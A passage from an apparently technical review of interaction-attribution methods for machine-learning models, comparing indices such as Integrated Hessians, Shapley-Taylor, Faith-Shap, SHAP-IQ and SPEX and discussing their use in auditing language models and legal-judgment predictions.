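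Integrated Hessians beat four faster methods on all five functions and did about as well as the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor, which take far longer to compute. For 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, even a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours.

The tie is weak evidence about which index is best, because the label contained no interaction larger than a pair. Without larger interactions, all the set-based indices give a pair its Möbius coefficient. For a product with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Hessians gives the pair half as much, but halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The test therefore couldn't detect the leak into main effects or show how an index handles interactions above the maximum order.

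The noise also removes more than the interaction. A term such as tanh(x₁ + x₂) consists mostly of the separate effects of its two features. For independent standard normal features, those separate effects explain the following shares of each term's variance:

| Planted term | Share explained by separate effects |
|---|---|
| Product | 0% |
| Cosine of the sum | 39% |
| Maximum or minimum | 85% |
| Tanh of the sum | 91% |

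A method can therefore do well on the tanh version by finding the pairs with the largest total effect, while only the product version isolates the interaction.

### Rank correlations and randomisation checks

In their 2020 preprint, Janizek and colleagues also compared the scores directly with the planted terms. Five normally distributed features formed ten pairs, with weights from 1 to 10 in magnitude. One label used products and the other used maxima and minima. The table shows the rank correlation between detected and planted interactions, first averaged over the dataset and then for individual inputs.

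| Method | Products, dataset | Products, individual | Max/min, dataset | Max/min, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Hessian at the input | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |
| Contextual Decomposition | 0.794 | 0.002 | −0.285 | 0.000 |

The Hessian at the input ranks the pairs perfectly across the dataset but is useless for a single prediction, probably because the second derivative of c·x₁x₂ is c everywhere, while the term's contribution changes size and sign from one input to the next. A good dataset-level result therefore doesn't assure an auditor that the method can explain one applicant's rejection.

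The low correlations for maxima and minima are harder to interpret. With a baseline of zeros, the discrete derivative of max(x₁, x₂) is never positive, but the maximum is positive for three quarters of inputs. The preprint's "true interaction contribution" seems to mean the value of the whole term. If so, the test counted correct interaction scores as errors. The difference between 0.313 and 0.271 is weak evidence that either index is better.

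Janizek and colleagues also ran two randomisation checks. They compared the trained network's scores with those for a network with random weights and those for a network trained on shuffled labels. Both rank correlations were 0, so the method does not produce the same pattern whatever the network has learned, though this is only a minimal requirement.

In a test of baselines on product terms, averaging over many baselines worked better than using either of two single baselines, and drawing them from the training data worked best. The journal version presents this as evidence that the baseline matters. But the best choice was predictable for this label because the features are independent with mean zero, so averaging (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂) over the training data gives x₁x₂, the planted term. Neither single baseline was zero.

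These comparisons all assume that the network learned the interactions as planted. A correlation above 0.99 makes this plausible for the strong interactions, but not for the weak ones. If the 20 weights are evenly spread, the three weakest product terms together account for only about 0.5% of the label's variance. The network could miss all three and still have a correlation above 0.99, and an index that scored them zero would then be correct about the network.

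The problem is worse when features are correlated. In Thackshanaramana's example, the outcome depends on education multiplied by experience. A tree model can learn the product, while a logistic regression spreads the effect over education, experience and any columns correlated with them. Both may predict equally well on new data. If an index found no product in the logistic regression, a planting test would record a miss even though that model contains no product.

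### Archipelago's planted functions

*How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduced Archipelago, which finds interactions and scores them in separate steps. Its detector, ArchDetect, computes a pair's discrete derivative twice, once with all other features present and once with all of them absent, and averages the squares. Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups, and ArchAttribute gives each group S the score v(S) − v(∅), its total effect.

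Their planted-interaction test used functions of 40 features, each set to 1 in the input and −1 in the baseline. They scored the rankings by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means every interacting pair ranks above every non-interacting pair.

| Planted function | ArchDetect | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of products | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
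| Two AND rules of 20 features each | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | not applicable |
| As above, but one rule needs its features at baseline | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.78 | not applicable |
| One 20-feature AND rule, and one rule mixing input and baseline values | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.55 | not applicable |

Tsang and colleagues say the other methods weren't designed to detect these interactions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because exact Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor scores would have had an AUC of 1 on the second function. Each 20-feature AND rule raises the output by 2 when all its features are present. The exact Shapley interaction index therefore gives every pair inside one rule at least 2/19, and Shapley-Taylor with a maximum order of 2 gives it at least 2/190. Both give exactly 0 to pairs that share no rule.

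The near-random results must come from estimating the scores by sampling, and the axioms have little to do with them. With 40 features there are about a trillion masked inputs, and a pair's discrete derivative under an AND rule is nonzero in only one of the 262,144 combinations of the rule's other 18 features. The results still matter to an auditor, who can only use scores that are feasible to compute.

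The functions also suit ArchDetect, because their interactions appear in the two contexts it checks. It would fail on x₁x₂x₃(1 − x₄), with an input of ones and a baseline of zeros. Features 1 and 2 interact only when feature 3 is present and feature 4 is absent. ArchDetect doesn't check contexts that mix present and absent features, so it gives the pair a score of 0, while the Shapley interaction index gives it 1/6.

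Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixed interactions among more than three features are absent. They have some evidence from a text model and an image model, where the list of top pairs stabilised quickly once they added a third context. But a developer who wanted to hide a forbidden combination could deliberately break the assumption.

### "A bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie"

Tsang and colleagues also tested the methods on this phrase, which comes from the Integrated Hessians paper. A sentiment model correctly rates it negative, but Integrated Hessians and Shapley-Taylor both gave positive scores to pairs of negative words such as "bad" and "awful". Tsang and colleagues expected negative scores and present the positive ones as a failure of interpretability.

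The positive sign is correct if the words are redundant. Suppose a model outputs 0 for a phrase with neither word, −0.9 with either one and −1 with both. The discrete derivative is

−1 − (−0.9) − (−0.9) + 0 = +0.8.

The total effect of the pair is −1. Both numbers describe the same model. The two words together make the phrase very negative, but much less negative than the sum of their separate effects. More generally, if a second insult adds almost nothing after the first, the discrete derivative is roughly the second insult's effect on its own with the sign reversed.

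So the question is whether the model really treats the words as redundant. Janizek and colleagues report the confidence of their model, a small transformer called DistilBERT, as the insults pile up:

| Phrase | Confidence that it is negative |
|---|---|
| a bad movie | 0.9981 |
| a bad, terrible movie | 0.9983 |
| a bad, terrible, awful movie | 0.9984 |
| a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie | 0.9984 |

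Probabilities flatten out near 1, so this table could exaggerate the redundancy. But three more insults also barely change the log-odds, which have no upper limit and rise only from about 6.3 to 6.4. As long as each insult would make the phrase much more negative on its own, an accurate index should give positive interactions. Tsang and colleagues explained a different model, BERT, but it would be surprising if the fourth insult affected BERT's output as much as the first.

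A larger comparison in the same paper has the same problem. It correlates each method's phrase scores with human ratings of how positive the phrases are, using the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores. ArchAttribute reaches 0.836, Shapley-Taylor 0.286, Integrated Hessians 0.128 and the Shapley interaction index −0.018. But Integrated Gradients, which doesn't score interactions, reaches 0.737 when its word scores are added up for each phrase.

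People who rate "bad, awful" as negative are judging the whole phrase, not whether the second word added less than the first. Janizek and colleagues call the comparison faulty for this reason, and prove that ArchAttribute's score is a group's Shapley value when the group doesn't interact with anything outside it. They argue that the fair comparison is between Integrated Hessians and ArchDetect, which was one of four methods that took less computation but did worse than Integrated Hessians in their remove-and-retrain test.

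I would side with Janizek and colleagues on the sign, but the complaint about readers is fair. Someone who sees "bad, awful: +0.8" in an audit could easily conclude that the model rates awful films highly. Printing the total effect next to the interaction would prevent this, and it requires no extra model runs if the report already includes the pair's discrete derivative at the baseline.

Agreement with human intuition is a risky standard for an audit. Tsang and colleagues want explanations to fit people's prior beliefs, partly so that users don't think a working model has failed. An auditor, however, is often looking for a model that seems to work but combines features in a way nobody expected.

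### Reconstruction by index and order

Muschalik and colleagues used their *shapiq* package to measure how reconstruction accuracy changes with the maximum order. They tested a synthetic function with a single interaction of varying size, and several real machine-learning applications. Their measure is a weighted R², where 1 means the scores reproduce every output and 0 means they do no better than predicting the average output. As in the Faith-Shap regression, inputs with nearly all or nearly none of their features present get the most weight.

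Accuracy generally rose with the maximum order, and pair scores were much more accurate than Shapley values. Faith-Shap improved with each increase in order, but Shapley-Taylor and n-Shapley values were not guaranteed to, although pairwise n-Shapley values were consistently much more accurate than Shapley values. At a given order, all the indices were less accurate when the interactions were larger.

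The lender's model shows the size of these effects. Suppose approval requires every one of the applicant's features, so that the model is one pure interaction. With the weights that Muschalik and colleagues use, R² comes to:

| Index | 3 features, order 2 | 4 features, order 2 | 4 features, order 3 | 5 features, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.95 | −0.20 |
| n-Shapley | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.91 | −0.46 |
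| Shapley-Taylor | 0.62 | −0.17 | 0.73 | −1.25 |

The negative values mean the auditor would do better to predict the average output every time. With five requirements, no efficient index can summarise this lender using only single and pair scores. Raising the maximum order helps quickly, but only because these models have so few features.

Faith-Shap is guaranteed to rank first among the efficient indices because it is by definition the best fit under these weights, as *TT-FSI* (2026) also notes. Its rank therefore confirms only that the software works. The useful result is the gap between Faith-Shap and the other indices, which is often small for n-Shapley values. Muschalik and colleagues recommend n-Shapley values as the default.

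Good reconstruction can also come with misleading pair scores. For the fraud alarm that needs two of three warning signs, Shapley values alone have an R² of 0.67. Adding pair scores with Shapley-Taylor lowers it to 0.33, so a higher order can make reconstruction worse. Faith-Shap keeps the R² at 0.67 but gives every pair a score of 0. R² alone is therefore not enough for choosing an index to find combinations.

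A high R² is a reason to trust the scores as a summary of the masked outputs, but only a perfect R² guarantees that each score equals its Möbius coefficient.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Oh tested separately whether a method finds the interactions in a known function and whether it finds them in a model trained on data from that function. Older planting tests had mixed these two questions together. Oh's method recovered every interaction in the functions themselves, with no false ones. On trained models, 86–91% of its top-ranked pairs for individual predictions were planted, compared with 91–95% for dedicated interaction methods.

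The drop between the two settings shows the extent to which training can obscure the planted interactions. Decision trees, for instance, change their output in jumps, which can create small interactions between features whose effects are purely additive in the original function. Oh's comparison is also more credible than most because Oh's own method performed slightly worse than its rivals. The comparison covered n-Shapley values, an exact method for tree models and a dataset-level statistic, so it doesn't settle the dispute between Faith-Shap, Shapley-Taylor and Integrated Hessians.

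*XAI-Units* (2025) builds models by hand instead of training them, so their behaviour is known exactly. In one model, a binary feature determines which of two weights applies to a numeric feature. The benchmark's correct answers are scores for single features, and they hold only for its baseline of zeros.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) fixes the weakness of the tanh test. Its synthetic data have an additive part and a pure interaction part that no additive explanation can capture. When the features are independent, the researchers can set the additive share of the signal exactly, and they vary it from 100% to 25.5%. In separate runs, they raise the correlation between features to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85 while holding the interaction weight fixed. This lets them tell whether strong interactions or correlated features cause a method to fail. They also warn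 that mostly binary data can't be used to distinguish between explanation methods that draw a curve for each feature.

The benchmark in *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) comes closest to an auditor's situation. It starts from real answers that three language models gave while playing different personas, and builds datasets that keep the main effects but contain no interactions. It then adds a known shift to the answers of every persona that has a chosen combination of attributes. One scenario copies a real pattern involving gender identity and sexual orientation. Because the benchmark plants the interactions directly in the answers, no network has to learn them first.

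The datasets with no planted interactions are just as valuable. Any interaction a method reports in them is a false alarm, so the benchmark can measure the method's false-alarm rate. The Integrated Hessians tests had no such control. Their shuffled-label check showed that the scores changed when the labels did, but a method could pass it and still report strong interactions in an additive model, which has none. For an auditor who may have to defend an accusation of discrimination, the false-alarm rate matters at least as much as the ranking of true interactions.

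## Estimating interactions in language models and long inputs

Computing exact interaction scores for n features takes 2ⁿ runs of the model, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to score. This is manageable for a short sentence, but for a long prompt the auditor has to estimate the scores from a sample of those runs.

| | 15 words | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Masked inputs | 32,768 | about 10³⁰¹ |
| Pairs | 105 | 499,500 |
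| Triples | 455 | 166,167,000 |
| Runs to test every pair once in the full text | 121 | 500,501 |

For their *shapiq* benchmarks, Muschalik and colleagues ran every masked input for applications with up to 16 features, which takes up to 65,536 runs per application. Running every masked input is impossible for 1,000 tokens. Even the last row, which covers only one context, would take 14 hours at a tenth of a second per run.

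### Permutation sampling and regression

The oldest estimators sample the random orders that define the indices. To estimate Shapley-Taylor pair scores, a program draws random orders, computes every pair's discrete derivative in each, and averages each pair's results. If the program reuses model outputs where possible, one order of 15 words takes 121 model runs and gives one sample for each of the 105 pairs.

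For the Shapley interaction index, an order counts for a pair only if the two words are next to each other in it. One order takes 30 runs but updates only 14 pairs, so averaging one sample per pair takes about 225 runs.

For Faith-Shap, the program can instead fit the index's regression to a random sample of masked inputs, drawn with probability proportional to the regression's weights. Every model run then helps estimate every score.

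In 2022, Tsai and colleagues compared these estimators on 50 film reviews of 15 words each, using a BERT sentiment model. They deleted words to make all 32,768 possible versions of each review and computed the exact scores from these. They also tested a tree model on bank marketing data with 17 features. The table shows how many runs each estimator needed to bring the mean squared error of the pair scores below 0.001.

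| Index and estimator | Film reviews | Bank data |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap, regression | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor, permutation sampling | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction index, permutation sampling | 3,960 | 10,422 |

This was an advantage for Faith-Shap at the time, but much of it came from the estimators. It is also irrelevant to which index suits an auditor's question.

The threshold is lenient too. With 105 pairs, a mean squared error of 0.001 allows one pair's score to be wrong by 0.32 if the others are exact. In one of the paper's examples, the strongest interaction in a review was between "blown" and "away", with a score of 0.28, so an estimate could miss it completely and still pass.

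Regression becomes much harder for long inputs. An input of 1,000 tokens has 500,500 single-feature and pair scores, and ordinary least squares needs at least that many model runs to fit them. Tsai and colleagues added a penalty that pushes small scores to zero, which allows fewer runs if most scores are close to zero.

### SHAP-IQ

Permutation sampling is wasteful because each output helps to estimate only a few scores. Fumagalli and colleagues solved this in SHAP-IQ by rearranging the formula. Since these indices are weighted sums of discrete derivatives, they are also weighted sums of outputs. Collecting the terms that belong to each output gives

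I_S(v) = Σ over T ⊆ N of (−1)^(|S| − |T ∩ S|) × w(|T| − |T ∩ S|) × ( v(T) − v(∅) ),

where w(t) is the index's weight on a context of size t. For a pair, an input with both features or neither counts positively, and an input with exactly one counts negatively. Each run can therefore update every score.

SHAP-IQ first runs the model on all the masked inputs that keep the fewest or the most features, as far as the budget allows. It then samples from the remaining masked inputs and divides each one's contribution by the probability of drawing it, so the estimates are correct on average. The samples also provide an estimate of the variance. If one draw has variance σ², the chance that the average of K draws is off by more than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²). Under this bound, halving the error takes four times as many draws.

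Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on 50 film reviews of 14 words with DistilBERT, using budgets of up to 16,384 runs. For groups of three words, SHAP-IQ clearly beat permutation sampling on both the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor, so the 2022 run counts for these two older indices are probably higher than an auditor would need today. Regression was still better for Faith-Shap, although SHAP-IQ beat regression on synthetic functions with 30 features. They conclude that no estimator is best everywhere.

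Long inputs remain a problem for this kind of sampling. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on the variance for the Shapley interaction index when every input size is equally likely. If n is the number of words or tokens, the bound is proportional to n for pairs and n² for triples. Going from 15 words to 1,000 tokens would take about 67 times as many runs to keep the same bound for pairs, and about 4,400 times as many for triples.

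### SPEX and sparse recovery

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid scoring every pair. Their method assumes that a small number of groups accounts for most of the variation in the output, and searches for those groups directly. It writes each output as a sum of Fourier coefficients F(T), one for each group T:

v(S) = Σ over T ⊆ N of (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T).

Multiplying F(T) by (−2)^|T| gives the Banzhaf interaction index of T. For the lender that requires both features, the coefficients of ∅, {1}, {2} and {1,2} are ¼, −¼, −¼ and ¼. The pair's Banzhaf score is therefore (−2)² × ¼ = 1, as before.

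The search has four steps:

1. Run the model on 256 masks with a special structure. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins and gives the sum in each bin. If only about 100 coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them.
2. Repeat this after switching a chosen set of features on or off in every mask. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched features. After several dozen such repeats, the pattern of signs identifies the group.
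3. Decode the pattern. The chosen sets come from an error-correcting code, a tool from digital communications, so the decoder can tolerate some signs that smaller coefficients have corrupted.
4. Subtract each decoded coefficient from the other bins that contain it. This can leave a new bin with only one large coefficient, so the program repeats the search until it finds nothing more.

Kang and colleagues use three independent sets of bins. Their standard setting takes 21,504 model runs for 12 to 36 features and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 features. For 1,000 tokens, this is less than a tenth of the runs needed to test every pair once, and the search also covers larger groups, usually up to about five features. For inputs of 14 words or fewer, testing every masked version takes fewer runs than their method.

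The SPEX paper tested its method on film reviews with DistilBERT and on two question-answering datasets with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting or adding numbers from a passage. The table shows the R² on random masked inputs. The three interaction indices have a maximum order of 2, and a dash means the computation was infeasible.

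| Input | SPEX | Faith-Banzhaf | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor | Best single-feature method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.30 | 0.68 |
| Reviews, 512–1,013 words | 0.73 | – | – | – | 0.61 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.17 | – | 0.29 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.63 | −19.14 | – | 0.38 |
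| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | – | – | – | 0.53 |

The test gives every masked input equal weight. SPEX and Faith-Banzhaf do the same, so the comparison favours them over Faith-Shap, which uses unequal weights. Faith-Shap's very negative value could come from this mismatch, poor estimates or both. The comparison with single-feature methods is fairer, and SPEX clearly outperforms them at every length. But its R² falls as reviews get longer, and for DROP it leaves about half the variation unexplained.

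SPEX can also convert its Fourier coefficients into other interaction indices, but some conversions are less reliable than others. A group's Banzhaf score depends only on that group's own Fourier coefficient. The Möbius coefficient of a group S, which Shapley-Taylor uses for groups below the maximum order, is (−2)^|S| times the sum of the Fourier coefficients F(T) over every group T that contains S. SPEX's search leaves out many small coefficients, and the resulting errors can accumulate in this sum.

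### Fitting a proxy model

Running a large language model tens of thousands of times still takes a lot of compute. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs by training a lightweight model to imitate the language model. They run the language model on random masks and fit gradient-boosted decision trees to predict its outputs, with each tree correcting the errors of those before it. They then compute the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. Keeping only about 200 of these gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping them all.

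ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, but it was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for a larger image-captioning model. Butler and colleagues tested budgets of 2 to 8 times n log₂ n runs on texts of up to 512 words. For n = 1,000 tokens, the same formula gives about 20,000 to 80,000 runs.

Decision trees work well here because when a group of features interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 inputs from a review task and a captioning task. When a group had one of the largest Fourier coefficients, on average more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one feature also had one. A tree can therefore find the group one feature at a time.

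A feature can have a nonzero Fourier coefficient without having an effect on its own in the sense of Möbius coefficients. The lender that needs both features has four Fourier coefficients of the same size, even though neither feature does anything alone. For XOR, by contrast, the single-feature Fourier coefficients are zero, so no first split helps the tree. Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees do badly in such cases, using simulations with ten random groups of five features and no smaller effects.

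Thies and colleagues developed a related method called ProxySHAP. It also fits trees to the outputs, then estimates the interactions in whatever the trees got wrong. Linearity allows this, because the score for the real model equals the score for the trees plus the score for the difference between the two:

I_S(v) = I_S(proxy) + I_S(v − proxy).

The program computes the first term exactly, without a Fourier transform. Each leaf of a tree applies only when certain features are present and others absent, and a short formula gives its contribution to any of the usual indices. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues had already computed exact interaction scores for tree ensembles in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, but they filled in absent features using proportions from the training data. For a proxy, it makes more sense to treat an absent feature as switched off, as it is in the masked inputs.

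ProxySHAP estimates the second term by sampling, much as SHAP-IQ does. This correction removes the proxy's bias but adds noise. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k − 1) for a maximum order of k. For triples among 1,000 tokens, the second condition requires far more than a million runs, so an auditor with a long prompt will usually have to accept the uncorrected scores and their unknown bias.

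Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and the best regression method, often by a factor of ten or more. Many of the tabular models were themselves boosted trees, which suits a tree proxy, but the advantage also held for image models, language models and graph networks. In a separate test on 200 image–caption pairs, each with about 60–72 features, the uncorrected version of ProxySHAP did best. The correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve the explanations.

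### Keeping only the important features

One way to reduce the computation is to score features individually, keep the top 20 and compute interactions only among those, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did in their Shapley-Taylor experiments. For a 1,000-token prompt, this reduces the number of pairs from 499,500 to 190, but it can discard features that matter only in combination.

Kang and colleagues use the review "Her acting never fails to impress" to show why interactions matter. Suppose a sentiment model's score drops by 0.5 when either "never" or "fails" is present alone, and returns to 0 when both are present. Each word's Shapley value is ½ × (−0.5) + ½ × 0.5 = 0, so both words would be among the first removed. Their pair score is 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1, which could well be the largest in the review.

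A better filter uses the size of a feature's effect and ignores the sign, so positive and negative effects can't cancel. One option is the feature's influence, a quarter of the average squared change in output when the feature is added to a random context. For "never" it is ¼ × 0.25 = 0.0625, the same as for a word that always changes the score by 0.5. With ten random contexts, an auditor could estimate influence for 1,000 tokens in about 10,000 runs. Using the full prompt as one of the contexts would help catch words that matter only when most of the text is present.

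Other methods score whole paragraphs, then look for important words inside the highest-scoring ones. They have the same weakness at a larger scale, because they can discard two paragraphs that matter only together. ProxySPEX doesn't discard any features in advance, but its trees can still miss features that matter only in combination, as in XOR.

### What a small error guarantees

If an estimate has a small error, the auditor knows roughly what the exact calculation would have given. Even then, the baseline may be a poor choice or the index may average over contexts that don't interest the auditor, and running the model more times won't fix either problem.

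Some scores can also have large errors even when the average error is small. Suppose the errors in 499,500 pair scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The largest error is likely to be about 0.15, almost five standard deviations, so a pair could rank at the top by chance. The auditor can rerun the top 20 pairs on the full prompt to check whether each one interacts there. This takes at most 61 runs.

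A surrogate with high reconstruction accuracy may still be wrong about the intact prompt, because its accuracy is measured on masked inputs. When each of 1,000 words has a 50% chance of being masked, more than 99% of these inputs keep between 450 and 550 words, so the text is badly garbled.

Rules with many conditions are especially easy to miss. Suppose a model changes its answer when ten particular words are all present. All ten appear in only one of every 1,024 random masks. If the rule shifts the output by one standard deviation and is unrelated to the other effects, missing it lowers R² by only about 0.001. In Fourier terms, the rule consists of 1,024 coefficients of about 0.001 each, all small enough for a sparse method to discard. Yet the rule is active on the full prompt, which is the input the user wrote.

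An auditor should therefore measure accuracy separately on masks that remove only a few features. SHAP-IQ's variance estimates help set error bars, but they don't account for a proxy's bias. The best available check on a proxy is its accuracy on fresh masked inputs of the kind the audit covers.

### Choosing features and outputs

Before estimating anything, the auditor of a language model has to decide what counts as a feature. Kang and colleagues used words for reviews and DROP passages, and sentences for HotpotQA. Larger units are much cheaper. If a 1,000-token prompt has 50 sentences, there are only 1,225 pairs. But the interaction between "not" and "good" in the same sentence then becomes part of that sentence's main effect. (Auditors of legal judgments, whose work the next section covers, have to make the same choice.)

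The output has to be a single number. For a classifier, this can be the probability of a class or its log-odds, and the choice can change the measured interaction. Suppose two words each add 2 to the log-odds, starting from 0. The four log-odds are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so there is no interaction. The probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, which give a discrete derivative of −0.28. The words appear redundant only because probabilities can't exceed 1.

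For free text, Kang and colleagues keep the model's original answer fixed and measure the probability the model assigns to it after masking part of the prompt. Each mask requires one model run and no text generation. But this probability depends on the answer's exact wording. If masking a sentence shifts probability from the original answer to a paraphrase of it, the measured value drops even though the meaning hasn't changed. Generating a new answer and measuring its similarity to the original avoids part of this problem.

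Auditors often care about a property of the answer, such as whether the model refuses a request or recommends a loan. They can generate several answers for each masked prompt and record how often the property appears, but the estimates are noisy. With 20 answers per prompt and a true rate of 50%, each rate has a standard error of 0.11, and a discrete derivative built from four such rates has a standard error of 0.22. Reducing that to 0.05 takes 400 answers per prompt, or 1,600 for one pair in one context. For a yes-or-no decision, reading the probabilities of the two answers directly takes far less computation, if the provider reveals them.

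### Syntax and distance

*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured interactions between tokens in Wikipedia sentences of up to 50 tokens. It compared BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, with GPT-2, which predicts the next word. The paper calls its measure Shapley-Taylor, but it is a discrete derivative in a single context, where every other token is present. The measure is also unsigned, so it can't distinguish synergy from redundancy. Each pair requires only four model runs, so no sampling is necessary.

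In both BERT and GPT-2, interactions weakened as the two tokens got further apart and as the pair got further from the predicted word. Among pairs at the same distance, tokens with a close grammatical connection interacted more, and this pattern was stronger in BERT than in GPT-2. Tokens within an idiom, such as "break a leg", also interacted more than average, consistently in BERT but mainly at longer distances in GPT-2.

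Because interactions weaken with distance, Singhvi and colleagues conclude that the models treat remote context as a "bag of words", in which each word contributes separately. A simpler explanation is that distant words have little effect of any kind, since a word whose removal barely changes the prediction in any context must also have small interactions. To support the bag-of-words claim, the study would need to compare each interaction with the separate effects of its two words. The findings on grammar and idioms are more convincing because they come from comparing pairs at equal distances, although word frequency or predictability could still explain part of the difference.

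### Multi-step answers

HotpotQA offers a partial test of multi-step answers because people have labelled the sentences needed for each question. Kang and colleagues measured what share of the sentences in each method's ten strongest interactions had this label. SPEX did better than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at every sample size. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

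This is good evidence that the answer depended jointly on the right sentences in that example. It doesn't show that the model worked through them in sequence, because a model that matched all three to a familiar pattern could have the same scores.

Kang and colleagues also studied an altered version of the trolley problem, an ethical puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley. In their version, the trolley is already heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. In the SPEX analysis, both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but the scores alone can't distinguish it from other explanations. Replacing the trolley with an unfamiliar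 vehicle would be a simple test.

A smaller Llama model got the same question right only 11.8% of the time, and its scores followed a different pattern. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, which warns that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This result is stronger evidence than the scores because the edited prompt is still a complete and sensible question.

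Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the internal parts of a model. They switched off random sets of attention heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 96 heads at a time, and measured its accuracy on 120 history questions. Interactions between heads, especially within the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in later layers. When they used the interaction scores to choose which heads to remove, the reduced model did better on new questions than when they used single-head scores. Unlike scores for words, these results come from interventions inside the model, but they show only which heads matter together for accuracy, not what each head computes.

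None of these studies scored the steps of a model's own written reasoning, which would be the most natural features for an audit of reasoning. Masking such steps is also a problem, because later steps often repeat the results of earlier ones. Suppose a model writes "12 boxes of 6 make 72" and then "72 minus 10 is 62". If the probability of the final answer is 0.1 with neither step, 0.6 with only the first, and 1 with only the second or both, the discrete derivative is 1 − 0.6 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.5. This negative score makes the steps look redundant, although the model may have needed the first to write the second.

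The auditor could instead delete a step, have the model rewrite everything after it, and record how often it reaches the same answer. This tests how the steps depend on each other, but the model must generate new text for every masked input, which adds the sampling noise described above. The directional scores of Baniecki and colleagues could also help, since they separate the influence of an earlier step on a later one from the reverse. The model might reach its answer without relying on the reasoning it wrote, so a useful first check is to remove all the steps and see whether the answer changes.

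## Audits of consequential decisions

With only ten features, an auditor can run a language model on all 1,024 masked inputs instead of sampling them. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and four other institutions, does this for models that choose criminal charges. Unlike the studies described so far, it also marks each interaction as legally sound or unsound.

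### The legal-judgment study

The study covers four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Two are general-purpose (Qwen2.5-14B and a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Qwen-14B), and two had legal training (SaulLM-7B in English and BAI-Law-13B in Chinese). The cases come from two English and three Chinese datasets, with 100 random cases per task. In each case, two senior legal experts picked ten informative phrases, and the rest of the text stayed fixed as background. A panel of 16 legal experts and volunteers voted on whether each phrase was relevant to the charge, irrelevant, or forbidden, meaning that it was misleading, such as a description of somebody else's crime.

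The prompt asks for the charge in one word. The output is the log-odds of that charge, summed over its tokens. Masking a phrase replaces the numerical representations of its tokens with a baseline learned using Ren and colleagues' method.

The explanation has two kinds of terms. An AND effect applies when every phrase in a group is present, and an OR effect applies when at least one is. To find them, the method splits the value function into two parts, v = v_and + v_or. The AND effects are the Möbius coefficients of v_and. The OR effects come from a similar sum that starts from the full text and removes phrases:

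I_or(S) = −Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v_or(N∖T).

For the lender that requires at least one of the two features, the Möbius coefficients are 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair, but a single OR effect of 1 on the pair gives the same outputs. The method searches the many possible splits between AND and OR effects for the one with the smallest sum of absolute effects.

An AND effect counts as reliable if its group contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The method divides an OR effect equally among its phrases and counts only the relevant phrases' shares as reliable. The reliable ratio is the fraction of total absolute strength that is reliable, counting only effects above a small threshold.

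By this measure, more than half of the interaction strength was unreliable. Positive and negative effects also largely cancelled out. The cancelled share was between 63% and 98% in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and 30% in the other.

In the main worked case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, injuring him slightly. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. SaulLM correctly charged Andy with assault, but only 41.5% of its interaction strength was reliable, compared with 44.5% for BAI-Law. In SaulLM, "death" had an effect of −1.04 and "with a shovel" an effect of +0.93, although both phrases describe what Bob did. The study concludes that the model tends to memorise sensitive words, such as weapons, alongside charges instead of working out who did what.

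### What reconstruction and sparsity establish

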